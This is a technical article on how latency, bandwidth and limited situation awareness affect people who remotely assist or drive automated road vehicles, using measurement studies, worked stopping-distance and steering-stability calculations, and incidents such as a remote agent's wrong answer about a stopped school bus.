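# Latency, bandwidth and situation awareness limits on remote operators of road vehicles

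## What remote operators do

A remote operator advises or controls a road vehicle from outside it over a data link, usually a cellular network. Robotaxi and driverless freight companies employ remote operators to help vehicles that drive themselves nearly all the time. At other companies, the operator drives the vehicle remotely with a steering wheel. *TUM Teleoperation* (Kerbl, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) gives Vay in car sharing and Fernride in logistics as examples. In both cases, the operator sees the street only through the vehicle's sensors, mainly its cameras. The images arrive late and with less detail than the scene had, and sometimes not at all.

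A driverless taxi on a two-way city street may stop behind a delivery lorry because the only way round crosses into the oncoming lane, which its programming does not allow. It then sends a request to a control room, perhaps in another state, where an operator looks at the camera feeds and approves a path round the lorry or draws a different one. *Smart Choices*, an article by the American robotaxi company Motional, describes almost the same situation, with a vehicle parked illegally across the travel lanes. Motional says its agents need only seconds to draw a path, but concedes that a pedestrian can step off the kerb in that time.

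### From the lens to the screen

The operator knows about that street only through a chain of devices, and sends an answer back through another. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain in general terms. Kerbl and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a working version with open-source software.

A remote operator's view of the road starts with the vehicle's cameras. They take pictures at fixed intervals, so a cyclist who appears just after one frame is not captured until the next. At this stage, missing information matters more than late information. A lorry can hide part of the oncoming lane from the front cameras, low sun can wash out a traffic light, and video does not convey the feel of the road or the brakes.

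Raw video from several cameras is too much data for a phone network, so an encoder in the vehicle compresses it. Compression takes time and loses detail, especially at a low bitrate (the amount of data per second used to send the video). A person standing beside the lorry may appear on screen as a smear that the operator mistakes for part of the load. In the Munich software, the operator can change the bitrate, crop a picture or switch off a camera during a session. Cropping a picture or switching off a camera narrows the view but keeps the remaining video usable.

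The video then travels over the uplink, from the vehicle to the cellular network. Signal strength changes as the vehicle moves and as other users load the network, and latency changes with it. Engineers call this variation in latency jitter. When packets fail to arrive, the software can wait for a second copy and show the picture late, or continue without them and show a damaged picture. The Munich system can send the video through several routers on different mobile networks to protect against sudden losses.

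A computer in the control room decodes the video and shows it on a monitor. Glass-to-glass latency is the time from light entering the camera lens to the picture appearing on the screen. A frozen picture of an empty street looks the same as live video of one, unless the display shows a warning.

Operators seldom work from video alone. At Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, assistants see live camera feeds, which they can rewind, beside a 3D drawing of what the car's sensors have detected, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). One of the Munich displays adds a map that marks detected objects with boxes coloured by class. These graphics restore some of the layout that flat video loses. They also reproduce the software's mistakes, and a box of the wrong colour looks as authoritative as a correct one.

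### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

Even with a perfect picture, a remote operator would still have to develop situation awareness. The usual account, which Mica Endsley proposed in 1988, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is in a scene, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

With the lorry, the operator first has to perceive the flashing hazard lights, the open tailgate and a cyclist coming up from behind. The operator then has to understand from these cues that the lorry is unloading and will stay where it is, unlike a lorry waiting at a red light, which looks much the same from the back but will soon move off. Finally, the operator has to anticipate that the cyclist will draw level just as the taxi pulls out, and that whoever is unloading may step into the road. Each level builds on the one before, so losing detail in the encoder can make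 the forecast wrong. An operator who cannot make out the tailgate will probably misjudge how long the lorry will stay.

The operator begins learning about the situation only when the request comes in, so they miss earlier events that a driver on the street might have seen, such as a lorry pulling up. They can recover some of that history by rewinding the video, but watching it takes time.

On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board had not yet determined the cause when it published its preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped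 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The lights may have been hard to see on screen, or the agent may have overlooked or misjudged them. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so being at the scene did not ensure that drivers stopped.

### Back to the vehicle

The operator's reply can be a click on yes or no, a choice of lane, a path drawn with a mouse, or, for someone driving remotely, continuous movements of a wheel and pedals. Entering the reply takes time and can introduce errors, such as a path drawn too close to a lorry because distances are hard to judge on a flat screen. The command then crosses the network back to the vehicle. It contains far less data than the video, so bandwidth seldom matters, but it can still arrive late or get lost. The steering and brakes then need time to respond.

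The loop delay is the time from an operator's steering or braking input to the operator seeing its effect on screen. It includes the time taken to send the command, the vehicle's response time and the delay of the whole video chain. On a good connection, it is a few tenths of a second.

The street has changed a little by the time a command reaches the vehicle, so designers put a check in the vehicle. In the Munich software, a safety module can pass a command on, restrict it or replace it with a safe stop. Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to US Senator Edward Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the remote assistant's view of the scene was out of date.

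This statement describes the design, and it fits some errors better than others. Sensors on the car can detect a pedestrian who has walked into the drawn path. A wrong answer to a question of meaning is much harder to catch, because the software sent the question to a person when it could not answer it alone. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, and the agent's answer then set it moving.

### Who performs the driving task

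SAE International, the engineering body whose standard J3016 supplies most of the field's vocabulary, calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". This task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. SAE defines two kinds of remote work, which differ in who performs this task.

In remote driving, the remote operator performs all or part of the driving task in real time. In remote assistance, the automated driving system (the onboard hardware and software that drives the vehicle without a human) performs the whole task, and the operator supplies information or advice so that the trip can continue. A remote driver would steer the taxi round the lorry and brake for the cyclist, whereas a remote assistant would approve a path and leave the steering, timing and braking to the system.

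Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software, which they divide into three stages (sense, plan and act). Input to the sensing or planning stage is assistance, while input sent straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. The distinction does not depend on the operator's equipment. In their example, a car has stopped because its software misclassified a shadow as an obstacle. An operator could turn a steering wheel to show whether the car should go round the shadow or over it, and this is still assistance as long as the software uses the movement only to choose between these two paths.

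Drawing a path for the vehicle can count as either remote driving or remote assistance. In one mode of the Munich software, the operator sets both the path and the speed, and the vehicle's controller follows them. Kerbl and colleagues class this as remote driving. Waymo's remote assistants also propose paths, but the car's software evaluates each proposal and may reject it.

A late suggestion to a planner that can refuse it mostly wastes time, while a late steering command makes the vehicle move wrongly. Shi and colleagues point out an exception. When an assistant tells the system to continue through an area where the system had detected an object, it may disregard that object, and its collision avoidance may no longer protect anyone there. The assistant then has to watch the vehicle continuously, and little delay is tolerable.

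A third role, the remote monitor, also centres on continuous watching. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote monitoring as continual oversight of a vehicle's operation from beyond line of sight, and allows one person to oversee several vehicles. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, add that the monitor can intervene only in very limited ways, typically by ordering the vehicle to stop. Shi and colleagues prefer to treat monitoring as part of the other two roles, arguing that a person can only watch well for something specific. Unlike an assistant who answers requests from the vehicle, a monitor has to notice danger without being alerted to it.

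Sources disagree on whether a person who monitors an automated vehicle remotely is driving it. FAME's *Remote intervention operator* (2024), an entry in a European project's glossary, says that a person who intervenes from outside while the automated driving system handles the steering and speed throughout is not driving. The Law Commission (2023), which advises the British government on law reform, considered a person to be driving if they monitor a vehicle with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention, for example because they must apply an emergency brake when a hazard arises.

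Much of the disagreement is about urgency. If a monitor orders a taxi to pull over because of a warning light, the onboard system still chooses where to stop and avoids traffic on the way. But if the monitor's job is to brake for a child the system has missed, nobody else will brake, so the order has to arrive in time. Waymo says its assistants do not routinely do either. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer requests and do not continuously watch any vehicle.

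### The stop as a fallback

All three roles have the minimal risk condition as a fallback. This is a stable stopped state that the vehicle reaches by itself when it cannot or should not continue. The AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, recommends as best practice that a vehicle meeting circumstances beyond its design bring itself into this state, after which it can request help. A lost connection also leads to this state. Motional told Senator Markey in a letter that a car which loses its link during a support session moves to a safe position, or keeps the one it has, and stops.

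A stopped car can still be in somebody's way, so "minimal" does not mean zero. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked and struck a schoolchild, who reported minor injuries, and came to a stop in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had braked on its own, and the assistant became involved only after the impact.

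Cars waiting for an operator's answer can also block a road. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that many of Waymo's cars stopped and held up traffic when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks. According to a Waymo statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, the cars had sent so many requests for confirmation at dark signals that a backlog formed and replies came late. Part of that delay was time spent waiting for a free operator, which a faster network would not have shortened.

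The time budget for a road hazard runs from the moment the hazard becomes visible to the last moment at which action can avert it. When a lorry blocks a taxi's lane and the taxi has already stopped, the budget is ample, because a slow reply from the remote operator will at worst delay the traffic behind. If a person steps out from behind the lorry, the budget is very short. Within that time, the video has to reach the operator, who must perceive the person, understand the situation, predict what will happen next and reply, and the vehicle must then respond. This section covers what a remote operator can usefully do within these limits, and how quickly.

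## Where the delay comes from

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed a research car at the University of Luxembourg over commercial 4G and 5G. About half a second passed between an operator turning the steering wheel and the result appearing on the operator's screen. The mobile network accounted for roughly 25 milliseconds (ms) of that, and the camera and steering mechanism for nearly 400 ms. Cars with quicker cameras and steering have shorter delays, but teams in Munich, Modena and the Netherlands also found that the network causes a minor share of the typical delay. At the worst moments, however, a congested uplink can delay a picture for longer than all the other stages combined.

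### From the street to the screen

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can miss a change in the street for up to 33 ms, and one that takes 60 can miss it for up to 17 ms. Exposing the sensor, reading out the picture and passing it to the computer also take time. Researchers usually report these delays as a single camera figure. A Luxembourg team reported about 120 ms, while Kerbl and colleagues in Munich measured 60 ms for the camera and drawing the picture on screen combined.

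Latency depends partly on the vehicle's equipment. *Open Source Software for Teleoperated Driving* (Schimpe, Feiler and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of an earlier version of the Munich software on two vehicles. Glass-to-glass latency was 104 ms on a full-size Audi Q7, at 40 pictures a second over a wired connection, and 241 ms on a model car, at 15 pictures a second. The lower frame rate explains only part of the difference, since the model car also had a much smaller computer.

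The encoder is the next source of delay. It saves data by storing mostly the differences between one picture and the next, and it usually starts only once it has a complete picture. In *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving*, Intel engineers Belogolovy, Dasalukunte and colleagues (2022) put this stage at 17 to 120 ms. The time depends heavily on the settings. In the robot control system of *TeleMultiStream* (2026), one hardware encoding mode took 4.0 ms per picture and another took 19.9 ms. The Intel engineers divided each picture into six horizontal slices and compressed each slice as soon as the sensor had read it, which reduced the combined time for capture and compression to about 8.3 ms.

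Video takes longer to travel over the uplink, from car to operator, than a simple network test suggests, because each picture is split into many packets and the operator's computer needs all of them to show it whole. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) streamed recorded sensor data from a car as it drove round Minneapolis. Steering and pedal commands took a median of 17 ms to travel over T-Mobile's 5G network, while lightly compressed pictures from the front camera took a median of 73.5 ms in the other direction. The pictures took longer partly because they are much larger than the commands, and partly because mobile operators build their networks for downloading. T-Mobile's network averaged 527 megabits a second for downloads and 78 for uploads.

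When the radio link slows down, the modem stores whatever it cannot send. Belogolovy and colleagues sent data at a constant rate and saw latency climb to 200 ms as packets piled up. To counter this, they measured how fast data arrived at the receiver and made the encoder compress more when the rate fell.

Beyond the mast, the video crosses the mobile operator's core network and the internet. Few teams have timed this leg separately, and test set-ups tend to keep it short. In Minneapolis the receiving server was in the same region as the car. In *Design and Evaluation of Remote Driving Architecture on 4G and 5G* (2022), den Ouden, Ho and colleagues put their network gateway about 2 km from a Dutch test track. The remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered the Waymo car in Austin was about 1,800 km away. Light in optical fibre takes about 9 ms to cover that distance in a straight line,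 and real cables follow longer routes.

Software at the receiving end can hold frames back briefly to even out the jitter. A longer wait gives smoother but older video. Belogolovy and colleagues set the waiting time so that about 95% of slices would arrive in time and accepted that the rest would be missing. They set up the compression so that the resulting damage to the video would clear within 16 frames, about a quarter of a second.

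Decoding takes another 17 to 32 ms in the Intel estimate. A monitor that refreshes 60 times a second then adds up to 17 ms, depending on when the picture is ready, and about 8 ms on average. The drawing software also affects the delay. Kerbl and colleagues compared their own display program with three common alternatives, which showed the same picture 17 to 38 ms later. The slowest added about as much delay as the LTE connection added to the Munich video.

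For the full video path, Intel's best and worst cases add up to 88 and 496 ms.

### From the operator's hands to the wheels

The return path, from operator to car, starts with the computer reading the operator's steering wheel, which took about 5 ms in Luxembourg. The control software there ran 100 times a second in both the station and the car, so a command could wait up to 10 ms in each. The network between them took 10 ms, compared with an average of 15.5 ms over LTE in Munich.

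Inside the vehicle, the command passes through the car's electronics to a controller, which repeatedly compares the actual wheel angle with the requested one and adjusts the steering motor. The Toyota Priuses in the Dutch trials exchanged commands with the car's internal network 25 times a second, so a command could wait up to 40 ms for the next exchange.

Steering motors differ a great deal in how much delay they add. In Luxembourg, the steering controller and mechanism took about 270 ms. On the Audi, Schimpe and colleagues recorded about 100 ms between sending a steering command and receiving the measured wheel angle, including network delay in both directions.

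Brakes have been studied less than steering. The Luxembourg and Munich teams timed the steering but not the brake actuator, although Kerbl and colleagues note that their vehicle was slow to reach the speed the operator asked for. Anyone calculating a stopping distance therefore has to assume a brake delay or take one from another source.

### One worked total

Provost and colleagues give enough detail to add up the total delay. They connected a stationary car in a car park to a commercial 5G network, with the operator's station in a nearby building, and took more than 100 measurements per network.

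| Stage | Time (ms) | How the team obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 120 | What remained after subtracting the other video stages |
| Frame interval and processing in the car | 39 | Frame interval plus timed processing |
| Video over the network | 15 | Picture size divided by data rate |
| Processing at the operator's station | 10.5 | Timed directly |
| Monitor | 8 | Average wait at 60 refreshes a second |
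| Glass-to-glass latency | 193 | Measured with a light sensor |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 | Estimated from USB traffic |
| Preparing the command | 10 | Software cycle |
| Command over the network | 10 | Packet capture |
| Processing the command in the car | 10 | Software cycle |
| Steering controller and mechanism | 270 | What remained after subtracting the other command stages |
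| Operator's wheel to car's wheel | 306 | Measured with motion sensors |
| Loop delay | 499 | Sum of the two measured totals |

The three totals are reliable, but the split is less certain. The two largest entries are remainders, so they include any error in the other rows. The 15 ms for video is the time needed to send an average picture at the observed data rate, and it seems to leave out the time the picture takes to cross the network. If that took about as long as it does for a command, the network's share of the loop would rise from 25 to 35 ms, or 7%, and the camera's would fall by 10 ms. The team's own test still suggests the camera is slow, since a similar one connected directly to a computer never got below about 100 ms from lens to screen.

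Half a second is also a low estimate of the delay in real driving. The sensors detected when the car's steering wheel began to turn, but a moving car takes more time to visibly change direction. The operator's reaction time adds to the delay.

### Four measures of one car

People quote four quantities as the latency of a remote driving system. One-way latency is the time a message takes to travel in one direction, and round-trip time also includes the reply. Glass-to-glass latency is the time from the camera lens to the operator's screen, so it excludes the commands the operator sends back. Only loop delay covers the whole chain, from the camera image to the vehicle's response to the operator's command.

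The latency figures for the Luxembourg car vary widely depending on what is measured. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) describes the same set-up a year earlier, with a modified electric Kia Soul using a smartphone as its modem on a commercial 5G network. The round-trip time was 28 ms in a plain network test. A driving command and the car's reply took an average of 47 ms over 1,000 samples, or about 23 ms one way. Glass-to-glass latency averaged 202 ms and ranged from 150 to more than 300 ms. The steering sometimes lagged the command by as much as 750 ms. Provost and colleagues later measured a loop delay of 499 ms.

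The conclusion also depends on which delay is measured. Testouri and colleagues judged that the 47 ms network round trip would allow safe driving at moderate to high speeds, but that the video and steering delays limited the same car to less than 20 km/h. The lower limit applies because an operator needs the video and steering as well as the network. A single latency figure published by a robotaxi company calls for the same caution, since it may not include all of these delays.

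Halving the round-trip time gives at best a rough estimate of one-way latency. The vehicle sends video in large pieces over the slower uplink and receives commands in small pieces over the faster downlink, so the two directions seldom take the same time.

### How researchers time the chain

Most teams measure glass-to-glass latency with light, a method Bachhuber and Steinbach describe in *A System for Precise End-to-End Delay Measurements in Video Communication* (2015). An LED flashes in front of the camera, a light sensor on the monitor detects the flash in the video, and a single device records both times. The sensor reacts within about 10 microseconds, so nearly all of the measured delay comes from the video chain.

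Kerbl and colleagues used this method to separate the network delay from the other delays. They ran the same cameras and software over LTE, over a cable, and entirely inside the vehicle, for 100 seconds each. The median delay was 160 ms over LTE and about 125 ms in the other two cases, so the mobile network added about 35 ms. Of the remaining 125 ms, the camera and drawing took 60 ms, and encoding, decoding and other video processing took about 65 ms.

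In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of 150 to 160 ms in the laboratory, using a lamp that flashed every two seconds. They then added the typical network latency of each radio link on Modena's test roads, which was 18 to 20 ms for 5G and 2 to 3 ms for ITS-G5, a short-range radio link to roadside units. The total of roughly 170 to 180 ms over 5G deserves some caution because it combines two experiments, and the laboratory video used a different compression method from the video sent from the moving car.

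Testouri and colleagues used a simpler method. They put a running clock in front of the car's camera, placed the operator's monitor beside it and filmed both. The difference between the two times shown is the delay. They could not always read the last digits and put their accuracy at about 50 ms. Their average of 202 ms agrees, within that accuracy, with the 193 ms measured with a light sensor the following year.

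Measuring one-way network latency requires two synchronised clocks. The Dutch team recorded every packet as it left one computer and arrived at another, then matched the copies and subtracted the times. Any offset between the clocks becomes an error of the same size in the result. Provost and colleagues report that synchronisation over the internet is usually accurate to a third of a millisecond but can be off by 4 ms, while GPS receivers kept their two devices within about 12 microseconds of each other. Round-trip measurements avoid the problem because one clock records both the start and the finish. Experimenters who add delay on purpose also need to check the latency. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) compares one-way latency before and after the artificial delay was switched on.

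The easiest way to measure steering delay is to send a command and log the wheel angle that the car reports back, as Schimpe and colleagues did, but the result depends on the car's own sensors and software. To avoid this, the Luxembourg group fitted sensors to the operator's and the car's steering wheels and timed the delay between their movements, which they call motion-to-motion latency.

Measured delay depends heavily on how "movement" is defined. In their first attempt, *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) attached magnets to the wheels and recorded when each magnet passed a fixed sensor. Over 5G, the median delay was 931 ms with the car stationary. At about 10 km/h, when the tyres resist steering less, it was 768 or 815 ms, depending on how the team synchronised the clocks. A few months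 later, the group used gyroscopes that detected the very start of the turn and measured a median of 311 ms for the stationary car. They attribute the difference to the magnets, because any hesitation in the wheel's movement before it reached the sensor counted as delay.

Both numbers probably describe real delays. The lower one is the time until the car begins to respond, and the higher one is closer to the time until the wheel has turned some distance, as it must for an operator to swerve round an obstacle.

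### Slow moments behind a good median

The median delay does not show how late the slower half of the pictures arrive. In Minneapolis, the lightly compressed front-camera video had a median network delay of 73.5 ms, but 16.2% of the pictures took between 100 and 500 ms, and another 8.7% took longer than 500 ms. At 30 pictures a second, two or three pictures every second would take longer than 500 ms if they were evenly spread.

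Fezeu and colleagues found that delays were not evenly spread. A late picture holds up the ones behind it, so delay built up over time. In one drive with three cameras, a drop in network speed raised the delay from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds. Such episodes could last more than half a minute, and the switch from one mast to the next was a common trigger. An operator would see good video for several minutes, then a long stretch in which the picture was seconds out of date.

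Stronger compression greatly reduced the delay. With the H.265 video format, under 0.5% of frames took more than 100 ms to get from the camera to being ready for display. Software that adjusts the bitrate to the network helped less than it should have. In one test with WebRTC, a widely used system for live video, the network slowed within milliseconds, but the software took about 10 seconds to lower the bitrate, and frames queued in the meantime.

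Den Ouden and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. Network latency was a small part of the total delay in their system, but it peaked at close to 500 ms, and they proposed a latency limit that 95% of packets must meet. This is better than specifying a median, but it sets no limit for the other 5%. Their driving results also come from favourable conditions, because they aborted runs in which pictures visibly dropped out.

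### What a faster network can shorten

A faster network can reduce delays in the uplink, routing, command transmission and modem queues, but in typical conditions this saves little. In Luxembourg, moving from 4G to 5G cut the median loop delay from 516 to 498 ms, though both services ran on the same core network, so a complete 5G network might do better. In Modena, the roadside radio link was about 16 ms faster than 5G, out of a total of about 175 ms. In the Munich comparison, replacing LTE with a cable saved 35 ms out of 160, which sets a ceiling on what a faster wireless network could save. *Remote driving* (den Ouden, 2022) attributes 10 to 17 ms of a total of about 220 ms to communication, excluding the operator's own delay.

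A better network cannot shorten the delays from the camera's exposure, the gap between frames, the monitor's refresh or the steering motor. It could shorten encoding and decoding, because with more bandwidth a vehicle could compress its video less, and den Ouden and colleagues suggest that it might even skip compression. This would need guaranteed capacity, since lightly compressed video produced the longest queues on an ordinary connection in the Minneapolis results. The Dutch project tested guaranteed capacity by having the network reserve a share for the vehicle, a technique known as slicing. Competing traffic had cut the video stream from more than 15 megabits a second to about 11, and the reserved share restored it.

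Better equipment in the car reduces delay far more than a better network does. The Audi's 104 ms of video delay and 100 ms of steering delay add up to about 200 ms. The 35 ms that LTE added in Munich would bring the total to around 240 ms, about half the loop delay of the Luxembourg car.

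## What delay does to stopping and steering

A remotely driven car keeps moving while the picture travels to the operator and the command travels back. It covers a distance equal to its speed multiplied by this delay before it can respond to a new hazard. The table gives this distance for four speeds, assuming the operator reacts instantly. The last column adds the distance the car then needs to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is firm braking but not an emergency stop.

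| Speed | Blind distance at 0.2 s | At 0.5 s | At 0.7 s | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.9 m | 2.2 m | 3.1 m | 2.5 m |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 2.8 m | 6.9 m | 9.7 m | 24 m |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 5.8 m | 14.5 m | 20.3 m | 106 m |

A delay of 0.2 s is slightly shorter than the Munich team's Audi would have over LTE, and 0.5 s is the loop delay of the Luxembourg car. Both figures come from steering tests, and brakes may respond more slowly. In *The effects of latency on teleoperated driving maneuvers*, Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) mention a delay of about 0.6 s before an automated car with a combustion engine responds to speed commands. Much of that may come from the engine rather than the brakes, but a total delay of 0.7 s is plausible.

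### Stopping distance

The total stopping distance is the blind distance plus the braking distance:

s = v·T + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, T the delay and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.5 s, the car needs 31 m to stop instead of 24 m. The delayed car is still travelling at about 27 km/h at the point where a car without delay would have stopped.

Blind distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with its square, so blind distance makes up most of the stopping distance at low speeds. At 2 mph, it is nearly all of the stopping distance, but the total is only about half a metre. At 65 mph, a delay of 0.5 s adds 14% to a stopping distance that is already very long.

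An operator can cancel the extra distance by driving more slowly. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, calculates how much more slowly. A driver inside the car at speed v₀ needs v₀²/(2a) to brake. Setting the delayed stopping distance equal to that and solving for v gives:

v = −a·T + √(a²T² + v₀²)

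For 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, this is −2 + √(4 + 193), or about 12 m/s, so the operator should drive at about 43 km/h. With the same delay and deceleration, the operator should drive at about 61 mph instead of 65 mph, and at about 6.5 mph instead of 10 mph.

At normal road speeds, the required speed reduction is a little less than a·T, so it grows with how hard the car can brake. With braking at 8 m/s², roughly an emergency stop on a dry road, a remote operator would have to drive at 38 km/h to stop in the same distance as a driver in the car at 50 km/h. Neumeier's choice of 4 m/s² therefore understates how much the operator would have to slow down to make up for the delay in an emergency.

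An operator who takes one second to react at 50 km/h adds another 14 m to the stopping distance, for a total of 45 m. Neumeier leaves reaction time out of the speed formula, assuming it is the same for a remote operator and a driver in the car. If that is right, the formula is slightly too cautious, because with one second of reaction on both sides, slowing to 45 km/h would be enough. If the remote operator takes half a second longer than the driver in the car, the matching speed falls to 40 km/h. The formula covers only the machine's share of the delay, not the time operators need to understand a scene.

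Neumeier applies the same reasoning to following another vehicle. When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the safe gap in seconds is the reaction time plus the delay. At 50 km/h with a one-second reaction time, half a second of delay increases the gap from 14 to 21 m. For bends, Neumeier assumes that each steering command takes effect late, so the car has to turn more sharply to stay on the road. The method moves the start of the curve forward by the blind distance, calculates the tighter radius that remains, and lowers the speed to match.

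Neumeier calculated how the method would affect a short drive through the German city of Ingolstadt. Assuming a total delay of 200 ms, with just 125 ms of that for the sensors and the vehicle's mechanism, the operator would have to drive at about 42 km/h, only 3 km/h slower than usual. With the Luxembourg car's half-second delay, the same formula gives about 38 km/h. Neumeier describes the approach as theoretical and says it still needs tests on real roads.

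Choosing a safe speed also requires a nearly constant delay, because the operator has to choose it beforehand. Neumeier proposes a buffer to even out the variation, but a buffer cannot absorb the longest delays. At 50 km/h, a car covers 56 m during a 4-second delay like the one in Minneapolis. A speed that was safe for the usual delay would then no longer be safe, and the operator might not notice until the video was already out of date.

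### Why the car weaves

Braking for an obstacle can be a single action, but steering takes continuous corrections, each of which depends on seeing the result of the last. Suppose a remotely driven car drifts towards the right of its lane. The operator sees the drift late and turns the wheel left. Nothing seems to happen, because the screen still shows the car before the correction, so the operator turns further. By the time the screen shows the car in the middle of the lane, the real car has already crossed the middle and is heading left. The operator then corrects to the right, late again and probably by too much again.

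*A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) attributes this oversteering to the lack of a clear link between what operators do and how the vehicle responds. People can adapt to slight delays by predicting the response. The next section covers experiments with human drivers that show how far this adaptation goes.

Ji and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and Toyota, worked out mathematically when the weaving dies out and when it grows. They replaced the operator with a formula that steers based on the car's sideways distance from its intended path and the angle between the car and the path. The formula's gains set how strongly it steers for a given distance or angle. Every steering command takes effect after a delay τ.

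In their model, speed and delay affect stability only through one number, the scaled delay:

τ̂ = v·τ / l

Here l is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, so the scaled delay is the blind distance measured in wheelbases. Ji and colleagues simulated a car with a wheelbase of 2.73 m, once at 2.73 m/s with a delay of 0.4 s and once at 5.46 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s. The scaled delay was 0.4 in both cases, and the car followed exactly the same path. This is because, as long as the tyres do not slip, a car with its wheels at a given angle follows the same curve at any speed, so the error depends on how far the car travels before the correction arrives.

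If the delay doubles, the car therefore has to travel at half the speed to steer as well as before. Stopping requires a much smaller cut. Suppose the delay rises from 0.25 to 0.5 s in a car doing 50 km/h. The operator has to slow to 47 km/h to keep the same stopping distance, but to 25 km/h to keep the same steering behaviour.

With a well-tuned controller, the delay can grow somewhat before the car needs to slow down. Ji and colleagues found that the gains that bring the car back to its path fastest remain stable until the scaled delay reaches about 2.5 times the value they were chosen for. Steering becomes poor well before that limit. With gains tuned for a scaled delay of 0.4, the simulated car swung widely from side to side at 1.0 and lost the path altogether at 1.4.

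Gentler steering keeps the car stable at longer delays, but it also corrects errors more slowly. According to the formulas of Ji and colleagues, once a correction is under way, even the best-tuned steering takes about 1.7 times as long as the delay to shrink an error to roughly a third of its size. With a delay of half a second, that is about 0.85 s, or 12 m of road at 50 km/h. When the delay is long, a person used to ordinary driving probably steers too strongly at first, and has to learn to steer more gently and wait longer.

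### Bends and irregular delays

A companion paper from the same group, *Fundamental Rules of Teleoperated Driving with Network Latency on Curvy Roads* (2024), extends the analysis to bends. Whether an error dies out depends on the solutions λ of this equation:

λ² + k₁(λ + k₂·l)·e^(−λτ̂) + l²κ² = 0

The gains are k₁ and k₂, and κ is the curvature of the road (one divided by its radius). The weaving dies out if every solution has a negative real part. Speed and delay appear only in τ̂, and curvature appears only in the last term, which is zero on a straight road. A longer scaled delay narrows the range of gains that stop the weaving. A tighter bend shifts that range, so gains that work on a straight road can fall outside it.

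Ji and colleagues showed this with one set of gains and a delay of 0.5 s. At 2.73 m/s (about 10 km/h), the simulated car settled onto both a straight path and a circle with a radius of 5 m. At twice that speed, it weaved before settling onto the straight path and never settled onto the circle. The group's other paper reports a similar result in a simulated car park, with a delay of 0.34 s and a top speed of 4 m/s. The car parked neatly when its route had a gentle bend (radius about 80 m), but ended up over the lines of its parking space when the bend was tighter (radius about 8 m).

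The group also tested delays that varied from moment to moment. In its worst network case, about 90% of video packets were lost, and the controller held its last command until new data arrived. Two simulated drives had the same average delay of 0.46 s but different patterns of late packets. The car took nearly the same path in both at up to 3 m/s, but very different paths at up to 6 m/s. With fewer lost packets, the results were close to those for a constant delay. Average delay therefore predicts steering reasonably well at low speed, but poorly at higher speeds over a bad connection.

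These results apply to a simplified car model steered by a formula. The model ignores tyre slip, which matters at higher speeds. The formula also received the road's curvature late, along with its other inputs, whereas a human operator can look ahead and begin to steer before a bend.

### A program loses the lane

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* tests lane keeping with a real video stream and a more realistic simulated car. Its driver is also a program, which finds the lane markings in the delayed video, works out the middle of the lane and steers towards a point ahead, aiming for 30 km/h. The program behaves the same way every time but cannot learn to allow for the delay. Khalil and Kwon, at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, ran it 30 times at each of six delay settings, 180 runs in all, on routes with straights, right-angle turns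 and long bends.

They report the delay they added to a system that already had a video delay of about 62 ms and a command delay of about 9 ms. The third column gives the approximate sum of the measured video and command delays.

| Added to video | Added to commands | Measured total | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 70 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 145 ms | 93.3% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 220 ms | 50% |
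| 225 ms | 0 ms | 295 ms | 36.7% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 295 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 395 ms | 10% |

Adding 75 ms of delay made the program fail 2 of its 30 runs, and adding another 75 ms made it fail 13 more. Khalil and Kwon place the stability boundary between 150 and 225 ms of video delay, although the number of successful runs fell most steeply between 75 and 150 ms of added delay. The failures began in bends, which fits the analysis of curvature. The program steered too far, then overcorrected, and the swings grew.

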